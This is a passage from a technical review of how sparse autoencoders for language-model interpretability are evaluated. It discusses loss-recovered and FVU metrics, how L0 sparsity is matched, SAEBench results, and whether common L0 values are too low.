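| Bussmann and colleagues, BatchTopK | Residual stream of GPT-2 small (layer 8) and Gemma 2 2B (layer 12) | 3,072 to 24,576 | 1 billion tokens |
| Bussmann and colleagues, Matryoshka | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream, layer 12 | 65,536 | 500 million tokens |
| Costa and colleagues, MP-SAE | Final layers of four vision models | 25 times the dimensions | 50 passes over 1.3 million images |
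| Karvonen and colleagues, SAEBench | Residual stream of Pythia-160M (layer 8) and Gemma 2 2B (layer 12) | About 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 | 500 million tokens |

| Study | Fidelity axis | How the researchers handled L0 | What they held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Language model's loss | Fixed the penalty and varied the width | Penalty |
| Gated | Loss recovered | Varied the penalty and compared curves | Compute per training step |
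| TopK | Normalised MSE, delta LM loss | Set $k$ and interpolated the other designs | Width |
| JumpReLU | Delta LM loss, FVU | Varied the penalty; took the nearest runs for ratings | Width and tokens |
| BatchTopK | Normalised MSE, delta LM loss | Set $k$ and tuned JumpReLU's penalty to match | Width and tokens |
| Matryoshka | Explained variance, language model's loss | Compared designs at several L0 values | Width and tokens |
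| MP-SAE | Explained variance | Compared curves | Width |
| SAEBench | Loss recovered | Aimed for six L0 values and compared curves | Width, tokens and order of the data |

### Why 98% of the loss can be a poor result

Loss recovered overstates fidelity in the residual stream because its baseline sets the activation to zero, which destroys almost everything the model has computed. This is why the widest autoencoder of Gao and colleagues could score 98.2% even though its reconstructions raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

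The two figures are compatible because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss is inversely proportional to compute to the power 0.05, an invented but plausible exponent, a model with a tenth of the compute has a loss of about 2.24 instead of 2.00. If setting the activation to zero raises the loss by 10, a rise of 0.24 still counts as 97.6% of the loss recovered.

Setting the activation to zero, which defines 0% on the scale, raises the loss by about 7.4 at layer 8 of Pythia-160M and about 10 at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. These figures come from measurements by Yin and colleagues, and are calculated by dividing the rise in loss under an autoencoder by the share of loss it did not recover. One JumpReLU autoencoder they tested on Pythia-160M, with 19 active latents, scored 92.2% on this scale, although it raised the loss by 0.58, which lowers the model's typical probability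 for the correct token by 44%.

Comparisons between sites are even less reliable. In the Gated SAE experiments, an autoencoder at an MLP output in Pythia-2.8B recovered 78.4% of the loss but raised the loss by only about 0.009, because the model depends little on that MLP. The ReLU autoencoder that Yin and colleagues tested on GPT-2 small recovered 98.6% but raised the loss by 0.142, about 16 times as much.

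Delta LM loss avoids this reference point, and the JumpReLU and BatchTopK studies both reported it. Gao and colleagues preferred to convert the loss into pretraining compute, which is easier to interpret in absolute terms. But the conversion requires knowing how the language model's loss depends on compute, which outside researchers rarely know for a commercial model.

At any one site, setting the activation to zero has the same effect for every autoencoder, so loss recovered and delta LM loss rank autoencoders in the same order. SAEBench could therefore use loss recovered as its main fidelity measure. However, loss recovered percentages make differences look small and aren't comparable between models or sites.

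### Which tokens count towards the average

FVU also depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Gao and colleagues rescale each activation to length 1 before training and before measuring the error. SAEBench divides all activations by a single constant during training, so an activation three times as long as another still counts nine times as much in the squared error. Equally good autoencoders can therefore have different FVUs in the two studies.

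Special tokens, which mark the start and end of a text or pad short texts, can have a large effect for the same reason. The activation at the opening marker can be far longer than those at ordinary tokens, and it is easy to reconstruct because it is always the same. Suppose it is 30 times as long as the others in a text of 128 tokens, and the autoencoder reconstructs it exactly with one latent. If FVU is 0.20 on the ordinary tokens, including the marker lowers it to about 0.025.

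Karvonen and colleagues exclude all three kinds of special token from every SAEBench evaluation. They say this is fairer because some public autoencoders, including those of Gemma Scope, were not trained on these tokens. Such an autoencoder might reconstruct a special token's activation very badly, and the activation's large norm would then worsen its score.

### Three ways to match L0

The penalty needed for a given L0 differs from model to model, as the settings that Bussmann and colleagues used for JumpReLU show:

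| Target L0 | Penalty on GPT-2 small | Penalty on Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 32 | 0.0018 | 0.005 |
| 64 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |

Reducing the number of active latents from 64 to 16 required a sparsity penalty 5 times as large on GPT-2 small and 20 times as large on Gemma 2 2B.

One way to compare designs at equal L0 is to interpolate between runs, as Gao and colleagues did on logarithmic axes. In the opening section's invented example, the old method has an FVU of 0.200 at an L0 of 25 and 0.105 at an L0 of 200. Interpolating on logarithmic axes gives 0.130 at an L0 of 100, the correct value. A straight line on ordinary axes gives 0.159, because the frontier curves below the line. This error is larger than the new method's gain in that example, so the choice of axes matters whenever the trained points are far apart.

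Another way to compare autoencoders at a target L0 is to take the run whose L0 is nearest to it, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did for the interpretability ratings in their JumpReLU study. Bussmann and colleagues object that this led to direct comparisons of autoencoders with significantly different L0. If FVU is proportional to $\text{L0}^{-0.3}$, a run with 75 active latents has a 6% lower error than an equally good run with 60, which is about the size of the gap between Matryoshka and BatchTopK autoencoders. The objection does not affect the published JumpReLU frontiers, which plot each run at its own L0.

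Bussmann and colleagues held L0 at exactly 32 in their comparison across dictionary widths, but left out JumpReLU because they could not fix its L0.

The most exact method is to retrain until L0 matches. Yin and colleagues set a target, trained, measured L0, and adjusted the target if the result was more than 1% off, for up to three more runs. None of the resulting autoencoders used over 1% more latents than the one it was compared with, though a few used up to 5% fewer, so any remaining mismatch mostly put their own method at a disadvantage. Repeated runs are practical when fine-tuning takes less than half an hour, but not when training a large dictionary from scratch.

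### Equal width, equal compute or equal data

Researchers also have to decide what to hold equal for a fair comparison, such as compute or width. This choice can change the result, as it did for Switch autoencoders, which beat TopK autoencoders at equal compute but not at equal width.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways to set the length of training. A researcher can aim for the lowest error achievable with a given amount of compute, as is usual for language models, or train until the error stops falling. They call the first approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. Researchers train autoencoders for their latents, and a wide dictionary can reach a low error early because it has more latents to choose from. Training to convergence takes more compute and needs a different learning rate, about four times lower in their experiments.

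SAEBench trains all its autoencoders on the same number of tokens. Wider dictionaries therefore use more compute, as do Matryoshka autoencoders, which take about 50% longer to train. The autoencoders also share a peak learning rate of 0.0003, which may not suit every width. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the highest usable learning rate fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the width, so going from 4,000 latents to 65,000 would lower it by a factor of four.

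### What SAEBench standardized

Before SAEBench, published rankings sometimes contradicted each other. Shi and colleagues note that whether Gated or TopK autoencoders perform better depends on the protocol. They describe a similar disagreement about transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one activation. The researchers who proposed transcoders reported that they matched or beat autoencoders, while the Gemma Scope team found them strictly worse at six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Both groups suggested that better tuning of one method might explain the difference.

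Karvonen and colleagues reduced this problem by training every design themselves. The designs were ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, p-annealing and Matryoshka, the last built on BatchTopK. For each design, width and language model, they aimed for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. They trained every autoencoder on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

They then scored the autoencoders on eight metrics:

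| Metric | What it tests | L0 that tended to score best |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions | High |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a written description of a latent predicts which texts activate it | Low |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent can identify a known property, such as sentiment | Moderate |
| Feature absorption | How much of a first-letter feature other latents have taken over | High |
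| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, but not its language | High |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off latents removes an unwanted signal from a classifier | Moderate |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off the latents for one class leaves the others alone | High |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology and little else | Not stated |

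Running all eight takes about two hours per autoencoder on one consumer graphics card, plus some preparation that researchers do once.

The scores have limitations. For automated interpretability, a language model reads a description of a latent and judges which of 14 texts activate it. Ten are random, so a judge that always answers "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time. Sparse probing scores fall in a narrow range and hardly separate the designs. The unlearning score relies on a single test set because Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on the others was too low for a drop to mean much.

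Karvonen and colleagues recommend training any new method at several L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside comparable baselines. Many of the scores depend strongly on L0, so a difference between methods at a single point could come from a mismatch in sparsity or from noise.

### The frontier under shared training

On Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents, most of the designs differed clearly only below an L0 of 100. BatchTopK had the best frontier in that range, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences were small, and only p-annealing and ReLU were still clearly worse.

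This agrees with the earlier finding that every newer design beats the plain L1 autoencoder. It does not confirm the finding by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who used 16 times as much data, that JumpReLU is slightly better than TopK. It also puts p-annealing behind Gated autoencoders, although the two had roughly tied on the chess and Othello models.

Using the same settings for every design does not guarantee that each is equally well trained. Yin and colleagues evaluated many of the SAEBench autoencoders again and reported how many latents were still alive. These are the ones for Pythia-160M that were meant to have an L0 of 40:

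| Design | Width | L0 | Squared error (× 100) | Latents alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4,096 | 44 | 3.68 | 75% |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | 38 | 2.62 | 76% |
| TopK | 4,096 | 40 | 2.50 | 100% |
| ReLU | 65,536 | 59 | 2.68 | 67% |
| JumpReLU | 65,536 | 36 | 2.15 | 27% |
| TopK | 65,536 | 40 | 1.82 | 88% |

At the larger width, ReLU overshot the target L0 by almost half and still had the highest error, so a closer match would have raised its error further. JumpReLU's error was 5% above TopK's in the narrow dictionaries and 18% above it in the wide ones. Its slightly lower L0 explains about 4 points of the 18. Much of the rest may come from dead latents, since nearly three-quarters of the wide JumpReLU dictionary was inactive. TopK has an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, which JumpReLU as published lacks. The Pythia-160M comparison therefore partly measures how well each design keeps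 its latents alive under one training recipe. We can't tell from these figures whether the same is true of the ranking on Gemma 2 2B.

A similar case arose with the benchmark's beta version, which its creators released in December 2024 and describe in an online post, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024). In that version, ReLU autoencoders had less feature absorption than other designs. After the researchers switched to Anthropic's improved training method of April 2024, ReLU autoencoders had the most. Karvonen and colleagues believe the earlier result came from a high share of dead latents, which left fewer specific latents to absorb the general ones.

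### Behind on the frontier but ahead on five metrics

Matryoshka autoencoders ranked only fifth of seven on the frontier at low L0. According to the benchmark paper, however, they scored best on five of the eight metrics in the usual L0 range of about 40 to 200: feature absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. The online post also mentions five metrics but describes the sparse probing result as only "near best", so the lead on that metric is doubtful. On absorption and spurious correlation removal, the margin was 30% to 40%.

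The differences were clearest at a width of 65,000 and, according to the post, may shrink or disappear in smaller dictionaries. As in the Matryoshka paper, most other designs got worse on absorption and spurious correlation removal as the dictionary grew, while Matryoshka autoencoders stayed roughly stable or improved. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka autoencoders were often no better than the alternatives.

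On Pythia-160M, the advantage in removing spurious correlations did not appear. Karvonen and colleagues think such a small model may not represent concepts like professions clearly enough for the test to work. This is plausible, but it means the main evidence for the advantage comes from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The Matryoshka paper is not independent confirmation, because it used the SAEBench metrics and designs and shares two authors with the benchmark.

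Karvonen and colleagues often found it hard to distinguish designs built mainly for better reconstruction on the other metrics. BatchTopK's lead on the frontier did not make it reliably better at isolating or removing concepts. They therefore consider a good frontier necessary but not sufficient. They also decided against combining the eight metrics into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and the result would hide the trade-offs.

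As a control, they tested autoencoders trained on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights. Autoencoders for the trained model scored much higher on most metrics, so these metrics reflect something the language model has learned. The exception was targeted probe perturbation, which measures changes in a classifier's accuracy. The classifiers start from a much lower accuracy on the random model, so the two sets of scores are hard to compare.

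### What 2026 papers kept and what they changed

By 2026, researchers could use baselines from SAEBench instead of training their own. Most of the autoencoders that Yin and colleagues upgraded came from its public collection, and they applied its standard evaluation to all of them. *Aligned Training* used SAEBench's two language models, layers, widths, learning rate and batch size. Both papers plotted L0 against fidelity at several sparsity levels. Readers can therefore compare the two papers' baselines directly, which was impossible for the papers of 2024.

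Training length still varies, and *Aligned Training* used only a tenth as many training tokens as SAEBench for its main experiments. SAEBench's results give some support for short runs, since its TopK and ReLU autoencoders with 16,000 latents had reached most of their final scores by 50 million tokens. But the scaling found by Gao and colleagues implies that a dictionary of 65,000 latents needs about 2.3 times as many tokens as one of 16,000. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that small changes in a score can reflect large changes in quality.

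Papers also report random seeds inconsistently. *Aligned Training* states that it used three seeds for one of its reconstruction plots, but gives no number for the others. Yin and colleagues repeated every fine-tuning run in their main results three times, but all the runs started from the same trained autoencoder, so the spread between them does not include variation between separately trained autoencoders.

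Numerical precision has received less attention, but it can affect the smallest differences. Both papers ran Pythia-160M with 32-bit numbers and Gemma 2 2B in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that saves memory. The loss of such a model usually lies between 2 and 4, where bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/64, or about 0.016. The six values of delta LM loss that Yin and colleagues report for Gemma 2 2B in their main results are all 0.016 or 0.031, which correspond to one and two of these steps. Two of their three comparisons on that model are ties, which rounding may have produced. The small spread they report between seeds suggests that rounding is not the whole explanation, but the paper does not discuss the question.

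The papers also ran only some of the benchmark's tests beyond reconstruction. Yin and colleagues ran its probing tasks, but gave the classifier all the latents instead of one. A classifier with access to the whole dictionary can combine scattered latents, so this version is weak evidence of whether any single latent matches a concept. *Aligned Training* included spurious correlation removal, whose results would not appear in a plot of the frontier alone. The aligned autoencoders did better on this test at every L0 on Pythia-160M. On Gemma 2 2B, they did slightly worse up to an L0 of about 110 and better above it.

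HierarchicalTopK, Matryoshka and Aligned Training were all tested on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, as was MP-SAE in its main language-model comparison. Sharing a setting makes the results easier to compare, but it also concentrates the evidence on one layer, so a design that suits this layer would look better than it is.

### Whether some L0 values are wrong

All these conventions treat L0 as a free choice and compare the fidelity of designs at each value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) dispute this in *Sparse but Wrong*, arguing that a given set of activations has a correct L0 and that an autoencoder trained at any other value learns the wrong directions. If L0 is too low, the autoencoder mixes correlated features because this improves reconstruction. If L0 is too high, it learns degenerate solutions that also mix features.

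A small example shows how a low L0 can reward the wrong dictionary. Take two features with perpendicular directions of length 1. On 40% of inputs only feature A is present, on 40% only feature B, and on 20% both are, so an input has 1.2 active features on average. Compare the correct dictionary with one whose direction for A leans towards B by 22.5 degrees. With the best possible non-negative activations, the average squared errors are:

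| Dictionary | At most one active latent | At most two active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Correct directions | 0.200 | 0 |
| Direction for A leans towards B | 0.117 | 0.059 |

If only one latent can be active, the correct dictionary omits one feature entirely whenever A and B are both present. A latent that leans from A towards B captures part of B as well, and this reduces the error by more than the small amount the lean adds when A is alone. A comparison at an L0 of 1 would therefore rank the wrong dictionary higher, and training would move towards it. Allowing a second active latent reverses the ranking.

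In the toy replication of the TopK study, autoencoders with too many active latents reconstructed their inputs better but recovered fewer of the true features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that helps find the correct L0 without knowing the true features. It finds the correct value in toy models, and in language models it gives about the same L0 at which sparse probing works best. They conclude that the L0 of most commonly used autoencoders is too low.

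The toy result is the stronger evidence because the correct L0 is known. For language models, the argument relies on sparse probing, which SAEBench found noisy. The best L0 for probing also seems to depend on the design, since wide ReLU autoencoders did best on that test at an L0 above 200. Scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation improved even above an L0 of 400, while automated interpretability scores were higher for sparser autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise between uses, not as an estimate of the L0 that matches the language model's own features.

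The plot is still worth keeping, as long as it covers a wide range of L0 values. Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, and a curve lets readers compare designs at whichever value later turns out to be right. Fidelity also depends on everything the dictionary represents, while the supervised tests cover only a few concepts that researchers have labels for. A dictionary that reconstructs badly leaves out part of what the model computes, even if its latents are clear.

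In SAEBench, the designs differed clearly on the frontier only below an L0 of 100. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that common L0 values are too low, many of the published gains lie in the range where better reconstruction is most likely to come from mixing features. A lead at low L0 is more convincing if the same autoencoders also do well on absorption or probing, or if the lead continues at a higher L0.
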